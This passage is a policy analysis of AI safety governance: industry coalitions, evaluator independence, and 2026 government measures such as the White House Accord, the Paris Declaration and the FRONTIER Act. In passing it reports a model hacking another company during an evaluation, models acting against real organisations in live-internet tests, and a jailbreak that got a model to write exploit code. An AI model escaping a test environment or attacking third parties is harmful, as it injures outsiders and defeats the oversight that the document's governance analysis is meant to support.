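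| | Responsible Care (1990s) | INPO | FMF (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | About one chemical company in eleven | Every US nuclear utility | Six AI developers |
| Who checks members | Members assess themselves | Visiting inspectors | Nobody at the FMF after admission |
| Penalties | Expulsion possible but never used | Low grades before peers, pressure on owners' boards | None published |
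| Insurance | No known link | Ratings affect premiums | No known link |
| Regulator behind the body | None that enforced the codes | NRC can shut plants | None that enforces the FMF's practices |

Parts of the nuclear model exist in AI, but outside the FMF. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. METR's shared assessment of four developers in early 2026 was something like an INPO review, though METR had to ask each company to take part. The US government has blocked or delayed particular models. In June 2026, for example, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful ones. But no coalition can call on that power when a member ignores its advice.

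Bankers also have less incentive than nuclear operators to worry about one another's mistakes. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can give up nuclear power after one bad accident because electricity has other sources, whereas people regard banks as too essential to close. AI developers are probably somewhere in between. The attack on Hugging Face brought criticism on all of them, but companies kept buying their models.

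Price regulation also limited what a utility could gain by taking risks, whereas an AI developer that releases a model a month early may win customers from the other members of its coalition. The same rules would therefore probably achieve less in AI than they did under INPO.

Offshore oil shows the risk of having one body both set standards and lobby. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded in 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute's role as the industry's main lobbyist had compromised its work on safety. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could reach. The government had copied many of those standards, and their weaknesses, into its own rules. The FMF says it does not lobby, which avoids the most direct form of this conflict, but most of its board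 members in December 2025 had policy jobs at the companies that fund it.

King and Lenox think a programme needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies, a condition that AI is far from meeting. They doubt that anyone could have done their study in an industry that reported less, and AI has no public record of incidents comparable to the government's inventory of toxic releases. Standard incident reports, which the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) might require, could begin to fill the gap if outsiders were allowed to read them.

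### Promises that change after joining

A developer can meet a coalition's entry rules with one safety policy and later replace it with a weaker one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing severe risks, is the best-documented example.

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, two months after it helped to found the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The policy set out capability levels and the protections each one required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, the company released version 3.0, which backed away from that promise.

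Its main justification was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so if Anthropic paused alone, it would fall behind its rivals. The world might then be no safer, and the company most willing to pause would have less influence over later AI development.

The argument has some merit, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause was valuable to outsiders because it would apply when pausing would hurt the company. If a company drops the commitment once competition intensifies, outsiders learned less about the company from it than they had thought.

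*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change. It says that the policy always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but admits that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". On this account, Anthropic used an option it had openly reserved. Its policy page, last updated in May 2026, also says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", which suggests that Anthropic expects its policy to change. Readers of any developer's framework should therefore look for the conditions under which it lapses.

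By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to a Future of Life Institute report. These four companies were the only FMF members that the institute rated. One of its reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost". Axios took the report to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

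Anthropic stayed at the top of the index after the revision, and its overall grade remained C+. The reviewers wanted it to restore the pause commitment, but they also praised its framework for being more detailed than most and for including commitments to third-party audits. Dropping one promise does not make a company careless, and Anthropic later delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, although it had not promised to.

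The FMF has no shared commitment on when to pause, though it might have been the natural place to solve the problem Anthropic described. Anthropic's main American rivals were fellow members, and if they had all accepted the same conditions for pausing, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop its own. However, such a commitment could bring antitrust trouble, and it could not have bound xAI or the Chinese developers.

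Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework did not affect its membership, because the entry rules let each company set its own conditions for a delay. A customer who relied on the membership list would not have noticed the revision. The FMF could fix that fairly easily by keeping dated copies of every member's framework and announcing each commitment that a member adds, weakens or removes.

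## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

Evaluators can be independent of developers in some respects, but none is yet independent in all. METR, for example, takes no payment from the companies it tests, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. But anyone who wants to test a closed model before release needs the developer's permission, and the developer can decide not to invite them back.

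### Five questions about independence

"Independent" can mean several things, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who chooses the evaluator?
- Who pays it?
- Who controls its access to the model?
- Who decides what it may publish?
- Who can end the relationship?

An evaluator can be independent in one way but not in another. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was a separate company from Enron, the energy company it audited, but it also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The paper adds that research on financial auditing finds that such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour.

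The table applies the questions to three kinds of AI evaluator. No coalition is publicly known to use a pooled fund to pay for tests of its members' unreleased models, so the last column describes how such a coalition would probably work.

| | Contractor hired by one developer | Non-profit that takes no payment from developers | Evaluator paid from a coalition's pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer invites it, and it can decline | The coalition |
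| Who pays | The developer | Donors | All members together |
| Who controls access | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless membership rules set a minimum |
| Who decides what it may publish | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the two sides negotiate | The coalition's rules |
| Who can end the relationship | The developer | Either side | The coalition |

Accenture, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic under contract, has other business with the company that it could also lose. NPR reports that Accenture has a business relationship with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of AI tools by companies. The two firms' press releases did not mention the possible conflict.

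The developer also chooses whether to have an outside test at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI had promised to work with outsiders only if it decided a model needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

A non-profit evaluator can still depend on developers' goodwill even if it refuses their money. METR is funded by donations, but developers have given it free use of models it would otherwise have to pay for. METR has disclosed that this support, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

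Outsiders often can't answer the five questions for a particular test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects and judged their independence from outward signs because the contracts were secret.

### What evaluators say about unequal power

Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power, and said that the terms an evaluator accepts come down to "how much dignity they have". OpenAI, for instance, allowed only a few days for SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio reduced the scope. Kokotajlo wants laws that require third-party evaluations and set how extensive they should be.

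Evaluators may have been in a stronger position since September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them. METR got better publishing terms from Anthropic in October than it had from OpenAI in June. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the problem, "as always, is money", because nobody has settled who will pay for this work (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

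Access also depends on whether a developer's employees feel free to talk. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from the same formal access, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

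### The AI Evaluator Forum and its standard

Evaluators have tried to improve their terms by agreeing on them as a group. Transluce's *Governance* page says the non-profit founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, a Princeton University group that tests AI agents, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The forum had twelve members by late November 2026.

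The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The standard bars developers from having organisational or financial control over their evaluators and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use it, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the European AI Office endorsed its key provisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits AEF-1 to Conrad Stosz and colleagues, including staff of METR and SecureBio. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules they are judged by, much as developers would in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

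On 18 September 2026, the forum published an open letter with stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want:

- evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
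- several evaluators in each company, free to say where they disagree with one another and with its staff
- direct contact with the company's board, and public release of findings after a time-limited redaction process
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report
- access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees

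Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business. The letter covers payment, access, publication and retaliation, but it lets companies choose their evaluators. A developer could meet every condition and still pick the most lenient organisations that qualify.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has serious gaps. One of its questions is whether any staff working on an evaluation are also employed by the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that somebody who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR listed the talks in its own disclosures, but the question about employment did not cover them. By contrast, the scientific journal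 *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

The standard also does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling its evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He compares the standard with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

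Most of these gaps look easy to fix. The forum could ask about the past four years instead of the present and add a question about job offers. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address, because disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back.

### AVERI and its assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". He defines such auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards.

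Brundage and more than 30 other researchers also proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can support. Level 1 roughly matches present practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Such a scale would be useful because a developer audited for four days and one audited for a year can both say that outsiders have audited them.

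At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would employ 14 people for two years. Even $13 million is less than Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture in a month. AVERI's donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, according to a news summary by AllMind. AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

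Employees of leading AI companies have donated too. Brundage says these people know "where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but METR says it takes no payment from AI companies' employees, and that rule is safer for an organisation that has to convince sceptics.

### Few evaluators, with much in common

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg called for a larger and more diverse set of evaluators. The call serves Meta's interests, but the problem he describes is real. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and the best-known ones share staff, advisers and funders.

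Rajiv Dattani, for example, has ties to METR, Transluce and AVERI, all founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He also co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which helps to fund AVERI.

Some evaluators also have ties to the developers themselves. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. METR has also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships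 with such staff.

Bak-Coleman describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators studied oil. METR similarly tests for conflicts by asking whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

Some critics worry that ties to a developer might make an evaluator too lenient. Others worry that ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, might make it too alarmed. An evaluator could have both biases, exaggerating the dangers of AI in general while going easy on the company it knows best. Shared funders could also lead evaluators to neglect the same subjects. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told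 Axios that many evaluations omit how often a model creates vulnerabilities in the software it writes. Someone who maintains software for clients is more likely to notice that omission than a biological weapons researcher.

The usual reply is that there are too few experts to exclude people with ties to AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means that "their careers have crossed" with those of AI company staff. Past employment at a company also does not prove loyalty to it. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. METR has since publicly criticised Anthropic's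 risk report.

Because experts are scarce, evaluators have good reason to employ people with ties to developers, but less reason to let them decide the conclusions alone. An evaluator could use a former Anthropic employee's knowledge to design a test of Claude and have someone else write up the result, which is roughly how the heart associations handle votes. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, suggests that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators.

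Adding more organisations would not automatically make the field more independent, though. Accenture and Booz Allen come from outside the small AI safety community, but they have clients and contracts to protect. A developer that chose one of them over METR would be replacing one kind of conflict of interest with another.

### When developers share a tester

An honest, independent evaluator can still make a mistake, and the mistake matters more when several developers use the same evaluator. The contractor Irregular, which has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, ran the test during which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked another company in 2026. If a contractor reuses a test environment that is not properly sealed off from the internet, every client's model could get out the same way.

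In the UK AI Security Institute's tests with live internet access, models from two developers similarly acted against real people and organisations.

Suppose six developers each need a test, and any tester has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in its set-up.

| | Six separate testers | One shared tester |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of developers affected | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 26% | 5% |
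| Chance that all six are affected | About 1 in 64 million | 5% |

When developers share a tester, it is less likely that at least one evaluation goes wrong, but much more likely that all of them do. Mistakes are also harder to find. If six testers examine six similar models and only one reports no danger, someone will probably ask why, but if a shared tester overlooks the same danger in all six, the results agree and look reassuring.

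An evaluation coalition would be particularly exposed, because shared tests are one of its main attractions. It could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by having a second tester build its own environment and repeat a sample of the work there. For hacking tests, the coalition should also have someone other than the tester check that the environment is closed before a model runs in it.

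### Remedies for dependence

Paying evaluators from a common fund is the remedy best suited to a coalition. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now test their own systems or choose the vendors that test them.

Suppose a tester earns $10 million a year, half of it from one developer. If it offends that developer, it can lose $5 million. If the whole $10 million comes from a pooled fund instead, no single developer can withdraw its share. But if the members vote on contracts and most of them dislike strict testers, the tester can lose all $10 million. A pooled fund therefore needs people outside the member companies to award the contracts, and contracts long enough to continue after a bad report. The Frontier Model Forum manages a pooled fund for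 research, but representatives of its members make up its board.

Koivula and Tlaie offer Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An inspector that also insures boilers has to pay for explosions, so it has a strong reason to find faults even when boiler owners fund it. AI evaluators do not usually pay when a model they examined causes harm.

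Random assignment takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Economists including Esther Duflo tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment achieved alone.

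It also relied on many auditors who could do the same job. If only one or two organisations can test a model's knowledge of virology, random assignment makes little difference. It might work sooner for tests of hacking and ordinary software tasks, where more firms have the skills.

Rotation has the same difficulty. A tester that knows it will leave after three years has less reason to please the developer, but it also leaves just as it has learned how the company works. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to change after five years but lets the accounting firm stay. An organisation like METR could make a similar compromise by rotating the people it sends to each developer.

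Certification, which SAFA plans for auditors, would keep out evaluators that lack basic skills or hide conflicts of interest. But developers could still choose among certified evaluators, and strict certification could reduce the already small number of evaluators. Guaranteeing evaluators the right to publish would probably help soonest, because it requires no new institution or additional experts. A developer could still choose a friendly evaluator and give it little time, but readers would find out.

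### Gray Swan's public tracker

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by not asking the developer for anything. Gray Swan pays for the tracker it launched in December 2026, so it can choose which models to test, and no developer can end a contract because of a poor score. The tracker compares models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including those that did badly.

This freedom limits a tester's access. A tester that arranges nothing with a developer can use only what it can buy or download, so it generally has to wait for the release. It cannot turn off a closed model's safeguards, read its full reasoning or ask the company how it trained the model. A tracker can show customers that one model cheats more often than another, but usually too late for the developer to fix the fault before anyone buys the product.

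Gray Swan, an AI safety company, also has business interests. A widely read tracker is good advertising, and the company works with Nvidia, which develops models and sells chips to many of the other developers. That does not make the tracker's results wrong, but Gray Swan should disclose such ties beside the scores, as AEF-1 would require of an evaluator with access to unreleased models. Outsiders can check a public tracker more easily than a confidential assessment if Gray Swan publishes enough of its method for others to run the same tests on the same models.

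## How do governments treat coalition testing?

No government is publicly known to give developers legal credit for belonging to an evaluation coalition, but governments use private safety testing in other ways. Some rely on companies' promises, some want to license or register outside evaluators, and the European Union legally requires evaluation. Governments also test models themselves.

| Measure | What the government does | Who picks the outside checker | Main sanction |
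|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (June 2026) | Tests models itself | Nobody, since officials do the testing | None known in the order, but officials used other powers |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Relies on companies | The company | None |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Relies on companies, plans a common framework | Not settled | None |
| FRONTIER Act (still a bill in November 2026) | Requires audits and licenses verifiers | The company, from licensed organisations | Suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
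| California's SB 813 (as proposed in 2025) | Designates private certifiers | The company | None, since certification is optional |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Requires evaluation and can run its own | The company | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Early access to models in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that offered developers a way to show the government new models before release. According to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), agencies were to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days. Six weeks later, Hassabis used the same maximum in his proposal for a standards body.

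The process is classified, so the public cannot see which capabilities bring a model under the order. A coalition such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would also struggle to design tests that match the government's unless its staff had security clearance.

Two episodes that same month showed how voluntary the arrangement was in practice.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to it under export controls, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but Anthropic could not check the citizenship of millions of users, so it had to shut out everyone, including Americans, for 19 days.

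The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. AI Central reports that Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that customers at first got half their usual weekly allowance. Only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5, the less restricted version.

The shutdown came after release, so it was not a punishment for refusing an early test. Commerce used a power separate from the order's voluntary scheme. But developers deciding whether to offer early access now knew that officials could withdraw a model from sale within days.

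OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the White House told it not to release the model to the public yet. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy reportedly made that decision because of worries about hacking. In early July, about twenty partner organisations that the government had vetted were using the model. OpenAI cooperated, though its chief executive made clear that he did not want the arrangement to last.

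Hashim called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models. He thought it good that the government was acting at all, but criticised it for having no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. AI Central describes a cybersecurity benchmark score that triggered the government's review of both models, and says that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below it. The two accounts are compatible, since officials may have had a rule for which models to review but none for when to approve their release.

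That second rule matters more to a developer because it determines how long the wait lasts. Its absence also harmed other organizations. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over the bans on Fable and Mythos, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access to it.

FMF membership made no visible difference. Anthropic and OpenAI are both founding members, but neither got an exemption or a faster review. The FMF does not test models, so it had nothing to offer officials in place of their own checks. If a coalition had already run a trusted hacking test on both models, the White House might have accepted a shorter delay, though officials worried about national security would probably have wanted to repeat the test.

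The Fable episode encouraged collaboration. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all FMF members, to propose its framework for scoring jailbreaks. A common scale would have been useful in June, when officials had to decide whether one jailbreak justified a worldwide shutdown.

The same episode may make companies less candid. Amazon and Anthropic have both agreed to share information about vulnerabilities through the FMF. If a flaw that one member finds in another's model can lead to a government order, companies may become more careful about what they put in writing.

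The White House's unpublished framework for voluntary testing could give developers credit for coalition tests without the public knowing.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord relies on companies to control themselves and to pay outsiders to check that they do. President Trump and six companies signed the one-page document. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the corporate signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

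Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, sets out four layers of control for each company:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The named subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
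- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses the same thing from outside.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The text treats auditors and evaluators as interchangeable, so a company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that its monitoring team exists, holds meetings and files reports. It could also satisfy the layer by asking specialists to try to get a model past the monitoring, and only this second option would test whether the monitoring works.

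The Accord also does not require pre-deployment testing. Its controls apply during training and deployment, so a company could comply without letting any outsider see a model before its release.

Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification. Companies do not have to publish the auditors' reports, so the public may have to rely on a company's own claim that it passed.

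The Accord also does not define independence. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then judge them. It could also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the biggest risks, and customers might read the favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and outside review of their work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but the omissions she describes are plain from the Accord's text.

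The government may have had political reasons not to name suitable auditors. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. Leaving the choice to companies meant the president could endorse outside checks without endorsing these organisations. But it also means that Anthropic can hire evaluators the White House dislikes and another company can hire ones unknown to safety researchers.

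### What the companies must do by the end of January

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA (2026) gives the dates from the White House statement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
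| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The meeting makes failure easier to see, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. The last step is less strict than the others, since companies only have to "aim" for the board meeting.

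The order of the steps is a little odd. A company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the two may have to agree on the scope of the audit before either knows what those standards are. The board's review is due on the same day as the standards, so the board can confirm that a policy exists but will have almost no evidence about how well it works.

It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own. The phrase "internal standards" suggests separate sets, but the Accord commits the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The White House says they agreed on 3 December to coordinate through the FMF, which may be the closest any government has come to giving the FMF an official role. The arrangement is odd for Nvidia and xAI, which were not FMF members in June, and it leaves out Amazon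 and Microsoft, which are members but did not sign the Accord.

The companies may have more at stake than the document suggests, because it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days run from that date, they end in mid-February 2027, two weeks after the Accord's last deadline. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. A company that wants to avoid a law has good reason to meet its deadlines while officials are still deciding.

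In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Congress had not passed when the Accord appeared and which Trump still opposed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made the House's earlier recommendations obsolete. Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies saw the Accord as a start.

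### The Paris Declaration

Several other governments also rely on promises but want companies to publish more. The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 (also called the Paris Call) followed a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France organised.

Published lists of the first signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) relays one from the Canadian Prime Minister's Office, which names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list has nine countries and nine companies. Global News counts Japan, which is not on the Canadian list, among the first supporters. Some of the confusion may come from attendance at the meeting, where the leaders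 of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone were present, along with the US Treasury secretary. The declaration also stayed open to new signatures.

BetaKit reported that Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris text when Canada announced its signature. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not refuse all such pledges. The Paris text asks for more publicity, which may have deterred them, but neither company is known to have given a reason.

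ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports, citing the French presidency's statement, that the signatories want a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the work of NAAIMES, the network of state AI institutes. They want evaluations to focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Non-sensitive results would appear in a standard format in a public repository.

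Developers also promise to disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, make independent evaluation easier, have a way to shut a model down, and strengthen their internal oversight. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

The repository would be the most useful part for outsiders. A hospital in Oslo could compare how two models did on the same kind of test, which neither the FMF nor the Accord makes possible. The repository's usefulness would depend on what companies regard as sensitive, though. A developer could plausibly withhold almost any detailed result on biological weapons and might be tempted to withhold embarrassing ones about hacking too.

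The French presidency's statement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The next steps may depend on the United Kingdom. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise and wants AI to be a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed technical cooperation but said countries could supervise models in different ways, which suggests that governments are not close to agreeing on common rules.

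### Licensing the people who check

A government can also leave the testing to private organisations and supervise the organisations. The FRONTIER Act would do this in the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes three tiers of developer:

- **All frontier developers** would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
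- **Large frontier developers** would also publish a safety framework and follow it, have an independent audit of their compliance every year, and publish an assessment every quarter of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- **Very large frontier developers** would in addition have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

Developers would apparently still choose and pay their verifier, so verifiers would still depend somewhat on their clients. But a verifier that could lose its licence for a dishonest report would have a reason to displease a client, which no AI evaluator has today. The effect would depend largely on how readily Commerce withdrew licences and whether enough organisations qualified for one.

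The bill, as Transformer describes it, would give developers no credit for joining a coalition. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could still become important if Commerce adopted its criteria for auditors or licensed it as an independent verifier. Adopting the criteria seems more likely and more appropriate, because a body that the largest developers founded and paid for would be a strange choice to verify them independently.

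The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would bar every other agency and the president from doing so. One official would then make decisions like those improvised in June 2026, under a legal standard.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill under revision on 20 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

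### State bills on auditing

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose how much they involved third-party evaluators in assessing a new model. The law does not require them to use any, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have created private certifiers. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that had plans for setting standards and checking that developers met them. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by their certified models. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill.

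That defence is the clearest example of legal credit for private safety checks in any of these proposals. But a developer would have had to get a model certified to earn it, and belonging to an organisation would not have been enough. The attorney general would also have considered whether a certifier was independent of the AI industry, so a body run by developers, like the FMF, would have had trouble qualifying.

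AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, concerns auditors. Under its 2025 version, from 1 January 2027, anyone carrying out an AI audit required by another state law would first have to enrol with California's Government Operations Agency. The bill itself did not require any company to have an audit. The agency would run a public website where people could find enrolled auditors and report misconduct, and auditors would have to follow rules on honesty in their reports. This is much lighter supervision than a licence, because auditors would mainly have to register and disclose, not show that they could find a dangerous capability.

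The two California bills would have complemented each other, since one gave companies a reason to seek outside checks and the other made it easier to expose dishonest checkers. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up audits of frontier developers, in SB 315.

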